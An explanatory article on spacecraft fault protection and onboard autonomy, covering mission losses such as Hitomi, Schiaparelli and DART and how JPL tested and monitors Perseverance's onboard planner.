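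For these events, engineers reverse the usual priority and write the commands as a critical sequence, which the spacecraft should complete despite faults. If a computer fails in the middle of the burn, the backup takes over, works out how much of the burn is done and continues it. A monitor that would normally shut down an overheating engine might get a much higher threshold, since damaging the engine is better than failing to enter orbit. NASA's Mariner 6 and 7 and its Viking orbiters, which went to Mars in the 1960s and 1970s, could already retry critical sequences, and Amini and colleagues write that this helped to reduce risk.

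The New Horizons team made the same choice for Pluto. During the flyby the probe ran in an "encounter mode", in which the software was to respond to a fault by correcting what it could and rejoining the timeline. A problem on 4 July had stopped the mission for three days. The same problem on 14 July would not have stopped it, even though the spacecraft, software and operators were the same, because waiting would then have meant missing observations during the flyby.

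The European standard, ECSS, is more restrictive. No planned operation, explicitly including critical ones, may require people to switch off safe mode. The ground must still be able to disable automatic entry, but only as a last resort in exceptional circumstances, and with protection against doing it by accident, such as requiring two separate commands. A European orbiter therefore has to keep a burn going through a fault in some other way, for example by switching to a backup quickly enough that the fault never reaches the level that triggers safe mode. The standard also forbids missions from depending on the ground to react in less than a set number of hours during critical phases.

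Whether the software carries on after a fault or stops, it follows a plan made by people. They decide beforehand which events are critical, write the sequence and specify the permitted retries. Software that carries on has more freedom to act, because it can keep firing an engine on a damaged spacecraft, but people still set the goal.

### Recovery without waiting for Earth

Amini and colleagues want to go further with "restorative fault management", software that restores a spacecraft's functions after it enters safe mode or acts early enough to make safe mode unnecessary. Their clearest example is a flyby of Jupiter's moon Europa, where radiation can reset electronic components. Such radiation put Galileo into safe mode several times. SatNews' *NASA's Juno back to normal operations after entering safe mode* (2025) reported that the Juno orbiter had entered safe mode during its 71st close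 approach to Jupiter. An average recovery of 56 hours is tolerable during a long cruise, but during a flyby the spacecraft would miss the observations it was sent to make.

They make a similar argument about ion engines, citing Dawn as evidence. The reboot that finally fixed Dawn was about the simplest remedy available. Software could have tried it soon after the drift began, which might have saved most of the 95 hours.

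Restoring operations safely requires knowing what went wrong, and safe mode is meant for cases where nobody knows yet. Dawn's engineers had a simulator, seven years of flight experience and help from outside experts, and their first ideas were still wrong. They chose to reboot the computer only after those ideas had failed, and considered the reboot delicate because the computer controlled everything on the spacecraft. A program that rebooted at the first sign of drift would also do so when the cause was a failing sensor. On New Horizons, the interrupted work had caused the overload, so software that resumed it could have overloaded the computer again.

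ECSS has rules against this kind of loop. Fault protection must not keep switching back and forth between a unit and its backup, and at the local level it must not reactivate a unit suspected to have failed. A recovery program could end in many different configurations instead of one, so it would need many more such rules and would be harder to test than safe mode.

Some options are less ambitious. Pujari and colleagues suggest that a spacecraft could diagnose faults better and send more informative health data, which would shorten recoveries while leaving the decision to people. Amini and colleagues ask only that a spacecraft at Europa recover enough to make the critical measurements. If the team wrote a fixed procedure for restarting one instrument, allowed one attempt and limited it to the hours around the flyby, the result would resemble a critical sequence more than an onboard planner.

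The statistics also support letting spacecraft recover on their own only in limited cases. Spacecraft spend only about 1% of their time recovering, so faster recovery would add little to most missions, while a wrong diagnosis could end one. Nearly all of the benefit would come in the few periods when a lost day is hard or impossible to replace. The ECSS standard already allows a spacecraft to repair faults itself unless it has entered safe mode, and lets each mission adapt the standard to its needs. A Europa mission that followed it would need to change the requirement that only the ground may start recovery from safe mode, and could do so for the flybys alone.

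## What happened when onboard software acted on wrong data?

Fault protection and other control software act on sensor readings and on values that engineers have stored on board. When either is wrong, the software can follow its rules exactly and still destroy the spacecraft. Investigators have published detailed accounts of several such losses, which at first seem like reasons not to give spacecraft more autonomy.

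### How an estimate goes wrong

Navigation software rarely acts on a raw sensor reading. It predicts what the next reading should be, compares the prediction with the measurement, and corrects by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

Engineers call *K* the gain. If the software predicts an altitude of 1,000 metres and the altimeter reads 1,010, a gain of 0.2 gives a new estimate of 1,002 metres. A high gain makes the estimate jump with every noisy reading, while a low gain makes it slow to correct an old error.

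Some designs also reject any measurement that differs too much from the prediction, because they assume the sensor has failed. This works while the prediction is roughly right, but if the prediction is badly wrong, the software rejects the readings that could correct it.

### Hitomi

Hitomi was an X-ray telescope that Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched into Earth orbit on 17 February 2016. Its gyroscopes measured how fast it was turning, and a star tracker measured which way it pointed. Gyroscopes have a small, persistent error, so the software estimated that error from the star tracker's readings and subtracted it.

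JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the events of 26 March, partly by simulation because the satellite was out of contact when the trouble began. At 04:10 Japanese time, after the satellite had turned towards a new target, the star tracker found its stars and the software restarted its estimate of the gyroscope error. The designers had chosen a high gain for this step so that observations could begin sooner. The estimate jumped, as it had after earlier turns. In those cases, further star readings had quickly brought it back down, but this time the tracker lost the stars almost at once and the estimate stayed at 21.7 degrees an hour.

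At that rate, the calculated orientation drifts one degree from the true one in less than three minutes. The tracker was working again by 04:14, but the software rejected any star reading more than one degree from the calculated orientation, which from then on included every correct reading.

Hitomi was not turning, but its software calculated that it was and tried to stop it with the reaction wheels, heavy wheels that turn a spacecraft by changing speed. This started the satellite turning, a little more slowly than a clock's hour hand, and its solar panels drifted away from the Sun. The wheels also built up momentum, because the magnetic coils that normally remove it work properly only if the software has the satellite's orientation right. By about 10:00 the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds, close to their limit of 120.

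A few minutes later the wheels reached the limit, and the software switched to a safe mode that used thrusters. The thruster settings, which operators had sent up on 28 February, contained sign errors. An employee of a support company had copied numbers from one program to another without knowing that the negative ones had to be made positive, and nobody ran the simulation that should have followed. With these settings, the thrusters pushed the satellite the same way whichever direction the software requested, so each correction made the spin faster. At about 10:37 the solar panels and an extendable boom probably broke off. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* put the cost of the satellite at $273 million.

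Hitomi carried a Sun sensor that could have exposed the first error, but its fault protection did not use the sensor to detect a wrong orientation. The sensor measured accurately over only 20 degrees, while normal observing allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off, so the project team feared that using the sensor would trigger safe mode unnecessarily and interrupt observations. The software instead checked the Sun's direction using its own calculated orientation, which was wrong.

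JAXA's example of a better design uses a Sun sensor with a wider field of view and enters a safe mode controlled with the reaction wheels once the Sun is more than 30 degrees off. With this design, Hitomi would have entered safe mode about an hour and a half after the error began. The backup computer would have started with a fresh gyroscope estimate, and the spacecraft would not have used the bad thruster settings that day.

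The designers had also considered having the software react to a long run of rejected star readings. They decided that people on the ground could watch for this instead, but did not clearly tell the operators to watch for it. Hitomi passed over ground stations in Spain and Australia three times that morning, beginning at 05:49, and sent data showing the wrong orientation each time. JAXA was using those passes only to measure the satellite's orbit, and nobody was monitoring the data.

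### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, sets out the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The last two minutes of the descent, on 19 October 2016, went as follows:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The software triggers the parachute |
| 14:46:03 | The lander drops its front heat shield |
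| 14:46:19 | The radar altimeter switches on |
| 14:46:46 | The software accepts the radar data after a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | The lander releases its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the surface at about 150 metres per second |

When the parachute opened, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its maximum. While the flag was up, the navigation software treated the lander as rotating steadily at that maximum rate, although it was swinging back and forth.

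The team expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate that preflight simulations had shown was possible, a flag that brief would have added an error of about two degrees. But the flag lasted much longer, and the error grew to about 165 degrees. The software calculated that the lander was hanging almost upside down.

The radar then measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become an altitude of −3.9 km. The software detected that the radar disagreed with its other estimates, but after five seconds it used the radar data anyway. The designers had reasoned that landing without radar was impossible, and had not considered that the orientation estimate might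 be wrong instead.

The negative altitude met the conditions for releasing the parachute. The software was set to switch off the thrusters when the sum of the energy due to altitude and the energy due to speed fell below a threshold, and the large negative altitude put the sum below it immediately. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters ran for three seconds instead of 30, and the lander began switching on equipment meant for use on the ground.

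A check that altitude cannot be negative would have caught the error, as would a check that it cannot fall from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. The software could also have tested the orientation simply by using the radar, which could not have received echoes from the ground if the lander had been upside down. The board thought that a lander with the same equipment and suitable backup modes might still have landed after the sensor error.

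Controllers could not have helped, because the whole descent took about five minutes, well under the average light time from Mars.

### DART

NASA launched DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) on 15 April 2005 to approach another satellite, MUBLCOM, without help from the ground. The mission is unrelated to the DART probe that struck an asteroid in 2022. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* describes a navigation error that wasted fuel for hours and ended in a collision.

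DART's main GPS receiver gave a velocity that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. When DART's estimated and measured positions differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the GPS data, including the wrong velocity, so the new estimate drifted too. The software reset about every three minutes throughout the flight, and the thrusters kept firing to correct errors that did not exist.

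The team had known about the velocity problem but never installed the fix. Most of the engineers thought the software did not use the velocity measurement at all, and their simulation assumed that the receiver measured velocity perfectly. The team had also lowered the gain shortly before launch, so the software gave too much weight to its own estimate. The investigators found that the original, higher gain would have stopped the cycle. Schedule pressure had kept the team from testing the change properly.

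For the final approach, DART was supposed to switch to a video sensor that could measure the distance to MUBLCOM. The switch required DART to fly through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres, 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the video sensor continued to supply only the direction to MUBLCOM, not the distance. DART could aim at the satellite accurately but didn't know how close it was.

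The collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance software. When DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that the satellite was 130 metres away and that the distance was growing. The investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision-avoidance sensor independent of the main navigation sensors. DART already carried a video sensor that could have measured the distance if the switch to using it had not depended on faulty navigation.

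Controllers had noticed irregularities hours earlier and later saw that DART was using too much fuel. They could not intervene because the designers had given DART no means of receiving commands. The designers considered this, in NASA's words, "philosophically consistent" with a demonstration of autonomy.

### Two losses at the Moon

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander on 26 April 2023, Japanese time, after the software rejected a correct altitude. ispace (2023) reported that the lander flew over a crater rim about 3 km high and its measured altitude rose sharply. The jump was larger than the software allowed, so the software treated the sensor as faulty and ignored its readings from then on.

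The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, as it was meant to do just above the surface. Its software estimated the altitude as zero, but the lander was about 5 km up. It sank slowly until its fuel ran out, then fell. ispace had included the filter to protect against a broken altimeter. The company changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Simulating a flight over the rim could have revealed the problem before launch. During the landing, the software could have retested the altimeter after its readings jumped, since a working altimeter would have kept giving consistent readings.

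Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe meant to map water on the Moon, failed for a different reason. Its pointing software turned the solar panels exactly 180 degrees the wrong way, according to the review panel's report, which NPR (2026) obtained through a freedom of information request. The reviewers also found "many erroneous on-board fault management actions". NASA's *LTB Anomaly Review Board DPMC Briefing* (2025) records a normal launch on 26 February 2025 and a sudden loss of signal the next day. With its solar panels facing away from the Sun, the probe had too little power to control its orientation.

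Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure* reports that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had not properly tested the pointing software before launch. According to the panel's report, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Stupidest Glitch Imaginable Killed a $72 Million Lunar Mission*, the team could have recovered from any one of the faults, given enough time. The fault protection should have given the team that time, but it contributed to them running out.

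### Why the checks failed

| Spacecraft | What the software calculated | What was true | Measurement that could have exposed the error | Could people have intervened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | It was turning at 21.7 degrees an hour | It was not turning at first | Sun sensor; rejected star readings | Possibly, had anyone watched the data |
| Schiaparelli | It was below ground level | It was about 3.7 km up | Radar echoes from the ground | No |
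| DART | Its target was 130 metres away | It was hitting the target | Distance from the video sensor | No, because it could not receive commands |
| ispace lander | It was on the surface | It was about 5 km up | Rejected altimeter readings | Possibly; a signal takes little more than a second |

In each of these four cases, equipment on board could have contradicted the estimate. Hitomi and the ispace lander rejected correct readings with no time limit. Schiaparelli's software had a five-second limit, after which it accepted a correct reading but combined it with a wrong orientation, so a time limit alone is not enough. A disagreement between two sources shows that something is wrong, but not which source to reject. To decide, the software needs a third source or a physical constraint, such as the fact that a lander cannot be underground.

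After losing Hitomi, JAXA told its other projects not to let software ignore a star tracker for long periods. It also told them to detect a wrong orientation using independent evidence, such as readings from a Sun sensor or the power from the solar panels. The second rule would also apply to a case like Lunar Trailblazer's, because panels that face away from the Sun produce almost no power.

But more checks bring more false alarms. Hitomi's designers left the Sun sensor out of the checks to avoid unnecessary stops, and the filter that led to the ispace lander's crash was itself a safety check. A team has to decide how many needless safe modes it will accept to catch a rare error, and Hitomi's team gave too much weight to observing time.

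People on Earth had supplied many of the wrong numbers. Someone had made an error when manually copying Hitomi's thruster settings. Schiaparelli's team relied on a sensor flag duration that nobody had measured when accepting the unit, and on a parachute model that predicted much gentler swings than the real ones. DART's team changed the gain late. Better tests might have caught most of these errors, but a test that makes the same wrong assumption as the software will pass. DART's simulations used a perfect GPS receiver, so running more of them could not have revealed the velocity error.

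### Do these losses argue against autonomy?

None of the three official investigations describes an onboard planner. Hitomi was following stored commands, and its control and fault-protection software responded to a wrong estimate by putting it into a fatal spin. Schiaparelli followed a fixed series of landing phases. DART's full name includes the word "Autonomous", but NASA describes its software as mainly a "pre-programmed, timed sequence of fixed commands" carried over from a rocket. The errors on the lunar missions were in an altitude filter, panel pointing and fault protection. Most of this behavior is E2 or E3 on the European scale, because people had written every response in advance.

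So the losses provide little evidence about how well a spacecraft would choose its own activities. They do show how fixed rules can fail in situations that their designers did not foresee. NASA's investigators criticised DART's software for being unable to adapt to unexpected inputs, and Tolker-Nielsen's board wanted landers to have more ways of continuing with damaged data. Both asked for more capable onboard software, and a Mars landing could not have been controlled from Earth instead.

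A planner would not necessarily have saved the missions, because it would have used the same estimates, and a wrong one could have affected more of its decisions. DART's software declared the fuel exhausted when about 30% was still in the tank. A planner using the same wrong estimate would also have cut the mission short. On Hitomi, a planner might have kept scheduling observations because its data showed the solar panels facing the Sun. Giving software more choices therefore makes an independent check on its data more important.

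The losses are better evidence for keeping a way for people to intervene when time allows. DART's controllers saw trouble well before the collision, and a command to stop the approach might have prevented it. Hitomi sent warnings for more than four hours before its thrusters fired. To intervene, JAXA would have needed staff watching the data and a station ready to send commands, but it had run operations around the clock for the first 11 days of the mission. The team had left out an automatic check because it expected people to do the checking, so part of the blame for Hitomi's loss lies with relying on people who were not watching.

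### What a handful of failures cannot show

We cannot estimate from these cases how often onboard software destroys a spacecraft, just as we cannot estimate from the famous command errors how often people make mistakes. Five losses would be a rate of 10% among 50 comparable missions and 0.1% among 5,000. Nobody holds an inquiry when a filter saves a landing. Even Hitomi's star tracker had behaved unexpectedly 19 times before 26 March without endangering the satellite.

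The public record of failures is selective too. NASA withheld the full DART report because it contained export-controlled information, and the panel's report on Lunar Trailblazer became public only after a journalist requested it. Most of these failures happened in the first weeks of a flight, during a landing, or on a demonstration, so they provide little evidence about spacecraft in routine operation.

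A fair comparison with JPL's command error rates for ground teams would require knowing how many decisions onboard software made and how often it acted on a wrong estimate, including when nothing broke.

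## Can software that makes its own plans be tested and predicted?

Few planning programs have flown long enough to show how often they make dangerous mistakes, so a team has to test one on the ground before trusting it with a spacecraft. This is harder than testing a fixed sequence of commands, because the program's next action depends on how the earlier ones went.

Suppose a rover has 20 activities for the day, and each can end early, end on time or fail. In a fixed sequence, an early finish only leaves the rover idle until the next start time, and a failure stops the sequence. Testers therefore have 21 outcomes to check, one in which everything works and one for each activity that could fail. A planner may rearrange the rest of the day after every result, so testers would have to check every combination of results, which is 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. The simulator that JPL uses most for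 such tests runs about eight times faster than real time, and would take more than a million years to run them all one after another. The true number is higher still, because an activity can end two minutes early or twenty, and temperature and battery charge also vary.

Engineers can test only a tiny fraction of these cases, but they can learn more from those tests by limiting what the planner can do. JPL did this with the planner that has scheduled most of the Perseverance rover's days since October 2023.

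### How Perseverance's planner works

Under the old method, a master sequence fixed when the rover woke up, heated its motors, started each activity and went back to sleep. Operators now send a plan file that lists the activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a time window, its power and heating needs, and any other activities it depends on. The planner decides when to start each activity, when to heat the rover's equipment and when to put the rover to sleep.

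The software has a scheduler, which builds the schedule, and a plan controller, which carries it out. About once a second, the controller checks whether an activity can start. It can start an activity early if the rover is idle, or delay one if the motors it needs are still too cold. If the delay is too long, the controller drops the activity and the scheduler tries to reschedule it.

The scheduler is "greedy", meaning it places activities in order of priority and never goes back to move one. This can make the mission miss an observation. Suppose the camera has to take two pictures, each lasting an hour. The more important one can start at 10:00 or 11:00, but the other has to start at 10:00. If the scheduler puts the important picture at 10:00, it has no room for the other. A scheduler that could backtrack would move the important picture to 11:00 and fit in both.

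In return, a greedy scheduler needs little computation. With 20 activities and five possible start times for each, a backtracking search might in the worst case try 5^20 arrangements, or about 95 trillion, while a greedy scheduler considers at most 100 placements. Operators can also trace how the greedy scheduler built a schedule, because they know the order in which it places the activities.

### Designing for tests

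The scheduler runs only after a new plan starts, the rover wakes up, an activity fails or drops out, an activity ends much earlier or later than expected, or a timer runs out (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*). The plan controller handles smaller deviations by shifting start times. Test engineers therefore know which events should produce a new schedule and can trigger each one.

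Perseverance's processor runs at only 133 MHz, and about 90 software tasks share it. The team designed the scheduler to finish within a hard limit of 60 seconds and estimated that it would take less than 30. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that it took six seconds on average in its first year of use.

Because the rover keeps working while the scheduler runs, the scheduler can't place new activities in the next short stretch of time, called the commit window. JPL researchers built a model that predicted how long each run would take, which would have let the software shorten the window for runs predicted to be short. The team left this feature out because the time saved did not justify the extra code and testing.

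The team also proved that the scheduler always finishes, by showing that each part of the algorithm works on a limited amount of input. An earlier design calculated heating with a root-finding method, which guesses an answer and corrects it until the error is small enough. The team replaced this with a table lookup, which always finishes in a fixed time.

The scheduler's running time still depends on the number of activities. The team's mathematical model of the scheduler includes a term that grows with the cube of that number, so doubling the activities could multiply this part of the work by eight. The scheduler therefore processes a limited set at once and adds more from a waiting list as activities finish. A plan can hold up to 100 activities in total.

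The proof shows that the rover will not wait forever for a schedule, but not that the schedule will be good or safe. For safety, the team relied partly on limiting what the planner can do. Gaines explains that it cannot move radio contacts or directly operate instruments. Like the master sequence before it, the planner starts command sequences that people have written, and its requests to sleep go through the same checks as requests from the ground.

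### Testing one ability at a time

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what the mission needs. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports 32 groups of tests covering 154 requirements for the planner's first release. Most were functional tests, each checking one ability, such as managing the battery or waking the rover.

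One group tested how activities depend on each other. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. An engineer sent a command that made A fail, and the planner correctly dropped C. It still ran D and E, because D required only that C had finished or was not on the schedule, and E required the same of D. Perseverance's drive team intended to link its activities this way, so that losing one would not cancel everything after it.

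Another test included the condition that activity X had not been scheduled. X did not exist, so the condition was literally true, but the planner treated it as false. This was correct because the requirements count any condition on an activity as false if the activity is missing from the current plan and the previous two plans. The software passed verification, but the result might still surprise an operator who entered the wrong activity number. Only validation can show whether such a rule suits its users.

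### Replaying real days

Functional tests can miss problems that arise when many activities interact. The team did most of its testing in 2022, after Perseverance had worked on Mars for over a year, so it could also test with plans the rover had used. Engineers converted plans from between sols 100 and 600 and simulated what would have happened if the planner had been scheduling the activities. These plans combined driving, sampling and photography, and the rover's records supplied real durations, temperatures and battery levels.

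Because the team had so much flight data, it dropped a planned Monte Carlo campaign, which would have run the planner through many randomly varied days. Reich and Chien write that the campaign would have been critical if the planner had been needed at landing, when no real plans existed.

Replaying real days tests common situations well but rare ones poorly. If a dangerous combination occurs on one sol in 10,000, a record of 500 sols has only a 5% chance of containing it. A set of 30,000 random simulated days would have a 95% chance, if the simulation gave the combination its true probability. Random tests can repeat a designer's mistake, as DART's simulations did. Replays are limited in another way, because people wrote the old plans for fixed start times and would write different ones for planning software.

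Engineers had tested the planners on two earlier satellites, Earth Observing-1 and the small IPEX, mainly with whole scenarios and random variations on them. Reich and Chien judged that this would not be enough for Perseverance, which is more complex and works in a less predictable environment.

### Four testbeds

The team used four testbeds, and each replaced more of the simulation with real software or hardware.

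| Testbed | Planner software | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating, mechanisms and instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Workstation Testset | Real | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mission System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Simulated |
| Vehicle System Testbed | Real | Real | Real | Real |

Engineers drafted a test on Plansim, where they could quickly see whether it produced the situation they wanted. They ran most formal tests on the Workstation Testset, and used the Mission System Testbed when a result depended on the real computer. The team rehearsed real driving and photography on the Vehicle System Testbed, a nearly identical rover on Earth.

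Scripts set up the tests, ran them and collected the results, often for several simulated Martian days at a time. People still had to look through the results for behaviour they could not explain, and then defend their conclusions in a review.

### What the tests found

The campaign for the first release found 57 anomalies. Engineers fixed some in the software and repeated the test that had exposed the problem. They worked around others, for example by adding a flight rule for the operators. The planner's safety therefore depends partly on people on Earth following rules, as the safety of ordinary commands does.

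Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. A motor needs more heating in the morning than in the afternoon, so changing the time of a drive changes the energy it needs. Two activities may share heating, and some heaters can run while the rover sleeps. The planner may also have to reschedule a drive when only some of its heaters have started.

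By February 2025, Reich and Chien counted 182 completed test cases, 59 problems found in testing and six anomalies in flight. Gaines attributes five anomalies in the first year to flaws in the planner's software. Two of them led to the loss of an activity. In one case the planner failed to schedule the activity, although the software was not the only cause. In the other, an unusual way of starting a plan through a relay orbiter exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the plan file. In both cases the team could still use the planner for its next plan.

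Some flaws were to be expected. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per thousand lines for the Space Shuttle's heavily checked software, and 0.2 for leading software companies. The planner has about 45,000 lines, so at those rates it would contain between four and nine defects after testing. Five flaws in a year fits that range, but that count is not enough to determine how many remain.

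Reich and Chien conclude that the small number of anomalies validates the operators' trust. It is good evidence that the planner works on ordinary days. But the planner had run for only 429 sols by late January 2025, and even if no failure endangered the rover in that time, the risk of one could still be as high as 0.7% per sol at 95% confidence. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, puts the total at more than 700 sols by December 2025. If none of those sols included such a failure, the upper limit would fall to about 0.4%, which is still too high to accept for a rover meant to last for years.

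### Reconstructing a decision

Operators need to know what the planner did yesterday before they can plan tomorrow, and they can't learn this from testing before use. In flight, the scheduler has run between 5 and 55 times per sol, about 16 on average, and each run can change the plan for the rest of the day.

With a fixed sequence, operators predict the spacecraft's state and compare it with the data that come back. If the prediction matches the data, they can be fairly confident that nothing went wrong. Castano, Rossi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* that this comparison stops working with a planner, because a small difference in temperature or battery charge can lead to a very different day that is still entirely normal.

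A planner can also hide a fault by working around it. If a battery gradually loses capacity, the planner might drop one low-priority picture each day and complete everything else. No activity fails, so a team that looks only for failures could miss the weakening battery.

Perseverance sends back a record called PlanSummary, which contains the whole schedule, the state of each activity, and the conditions at the start and end of the scheduling run. It leaves out most of the intermediate steps, because the scheduler goes through many versions of the plan in a single run and sending them all would use too much of the radio link's capacity.

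Engineers on Earth can recover the missing steps with a tool called test_gen, which runs the planner's own scheduling code from the starting conditions recorded on Mars and shows every step, including the predicted energy and power use. If a picture disappeared from the schedule, they can find out which limit excluded it. This works only because the code produces the same schedule whenever it starts from the same conditions. A planner that made random choices would also have to record those choices.

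Rerunning a planner on its recorded data shows what it did with the data, but not whether the data were right. If Hitomi's software had kept such a record, a rerun would have produced the same wrong orientation.

### Predicting the schedule or guaranteeing its limits

Operators also want to know beforehand what the rover will do. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, list "reasonable predictability" among the requirements for the ground software. Copilot, the team's scheduling tool on Earth, uses the same underlying algorithms as the rover. Operators use another tool, Crosscheck, to find out why an activity did not fit. They then run the plan through a simulation built from real flight software modules, which starts from the rover's latest data and imitates both the activities and the rescheduling.

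The prediction can still be wrong even when the simulation on Earth runs the same code as the rover, because the simulation has to use forecasts of temperature and battery charge where the rover uses measurements. If a drive takes longer on Mars than in the simulation, the scheduler will also run at a different time and may produce a different plan.

Operators do not need to know the exact schedule to keep a rover safe. Suppose they allow a picture to start between 13:00 and 15:00, require it to follow the drive, forbid it during a radio contact and set a minimum battery charge of 40%. They may not know whether the rover will take the picture at 13:10 or 14:25, because that depends on how long the drive takes. They can still accept either time if they have evidence that the planner will never break these four limits, however long the drive takes.

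Tests of the limits are also easier to judge, because a program can check any schedule against a list of limits even if nobody has worked out the best schedule in advance.

The planner can break a limit if its estimates are wrong. It checks the predicted battery charge, so if an activity uses more power than the plan file states, the actual charge can fall below the minimum. Perseverance therefore keeps its usual fault monitors, which also guard against bad commands from Earth, and has additional ones for battery charge and plan errors. A schedule can also stay within limits without being useful. For example, a planner could satisfy every limit on battery charge by leaving the rover asleep all day.

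Operators can make the schedule more predictable by adding constraints. Ten activities have more than 3.6 million possible orders if they can run in any order, but only one if operators specify the full sequence. Operators can even fix an activity to an exact start time. For the planner's first months of use, the ground software automatically added ordering and timing constraints to every plan. However, each constraint removes some of the freedom that lets the planner save time and energy.

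### Can operators work with uncertain plans?

Perseverance's team sees new data from the rover on most sols. A spacecraft at Neptune would have much longer communication delays and only brief chances to observe a moon. JPL used such a mission as the test case for a research programme on how people would operate a more autonomous spacecraft. The programme was scheduled for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, and some of its tools built on the work for Perseverance.

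*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* reports a three-day trial with six participants, who planned observations of Neptune's moon Triton using mock-ups of the proposed tools. The researchers added a newly discovered plume to the scenario, which might vanish before the next flyby, and later a camera reset that left the spacecraft without some of its planned pictures. The participants saw forecasts based on 10,000 simulated outcomes.

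The forecasts changed what the scientists argued about. On a conventional mission, they decide which observations to cut so that the rest fit. Here they could include more than would fit and rank them, and the planner would drop the lowest priorities. When one scientist added an observation, the likelihood of a colleague's observation fell from almost 100% to 70%, and the colleague felt that the change had compromised it. The participants then discussed ways to solve the problem without autonomy. In another discussion, they assumed that the spacecraft could not make all three of the observations they wanted, and only later learned that the simulations showed a 2% chance that it could. One participant complained that they could have spent a month arguing over a false assumption.

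The participants generally completed their tasks, but two of the six came from the research team and already knew the scenario. The tools were mock-ups that a researcher operated for them. The trial shows that people could understand the forecasts, but gives little evidence that they would notice a dangerous plan among thousands of harmless ones. Castano and colleagues later reported that operators in another simulation, which covered several flybys, interpreted the planner's decisions with confidence, though confidence alone does not show that their interpretations were correct.

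The researchers also worked on the harder problem of interpreting a failure to detect something. If a spacecraft detects no plumes, there may have been none, or its detection threshold may be too high. They proposed software that uses data from several flybys to compare how likely such explanations are.

Both studies gave an important role to an "autonomy engineer", who understands the planner and can explain it to the scientists and other operators. In *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft*, Vaquero, Chien and colleagues (2023) recommended early training and warned teams not to underestimate the work of turning their intentions into goals. CADRE, a demonstration with several lunar rovers, has adopted the programme's tool for writing those goals.

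### What formal methods add

Testing can find errors but can't prove that none remain. Formal methods use mathematics or systematic search to prove that software has a certain property, such as never running the rover's arm during a drive. One such method, model checking, examines every state that a model of the software can reach. Many of the 3.5 billion histories in the earlier example may lead to the same state, which the checker needs to examine only once.

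Model checking has found real faults, including several timing errors in the Remote Agent software before it flew in 1999. But Chien found that the only formal methods most teams had used were static analysers, which search code for common mistakes without running it. Testing and human review made up most of the work on every autonomous system he surveyed.

He gives four reasons. Engineers must first precisely describe the software and the property they want to prove, and that description may be wrong. Spacecraft also involve continuous quantities such as energy, time and direction, which are hard to represent. For example, battery levels of 61.2% and 61.3% count as different states unless someone decides that the difference doesn't matter. Even a simplified model can have too many states to search. Finally, few people have the expertise to choose a simplification that is both manageable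 and faithful to the spacecraft.

A partial search can find errors faster than ordinary tests, but like them it cannot rule out errors it has not reached. Chien nevertheless expects formal methods to become essential, because the number of test cases grows too quickly as planners become more complex. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026), which summarises a report from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls them "essential, not optional", but current practice falls well short of that.

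### Planners that learn

Engineers wrote the rules in Perseverance's planner, so they could examine the algorithm and prove that it finishes. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set during training, and reading those numbers does not reveal a rule for each decision. Engineers could rerun a fixed network from recorded conditions, as they do with Perseverance's planner, but they would see calculations instead of reasons such as "not enough battery".

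NASA's article on the software gap lists better assurance for AI-based systems as a goal, but gives no test that a learned component must pass. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) is more specific, describing stages for a satellite agent trained through trial and error in simulation. Engineers would first test it on old data from a similar satellite. At a later stage, the agent would act on its own, but people would have approved the types of action beforehand. The paper also proposes sampling the agent's decisions to work out how it behaves. This could reveal patterns, but like testing on a sample of days, it can miss rare cases.

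*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests a different safeguard, for a planner based on a large, general-purpose AI model. The system can withhold an irreversible action that the planner proposes while it is unclear whether its conditions hold. The researchers ran 165 full simulations and 254,000 simpler random trials. In some runs, they inserted an irreversible action too early so they could test the safeguard without waiting for the planner to make that mistake.

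Under one definition, an action is hazardous if it is irreversible and at least one of its conditions is actually false when the robot receives the command. Schiaparelli's parachute release was hazardous by that definition, since the lander was still 3.7 km up. A rule that withheld the release would have saved the lander only if the software had then worked out the true altitude before the lander reached the ground.

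## How did the Perseverance team hand over the rover's daily schedule?

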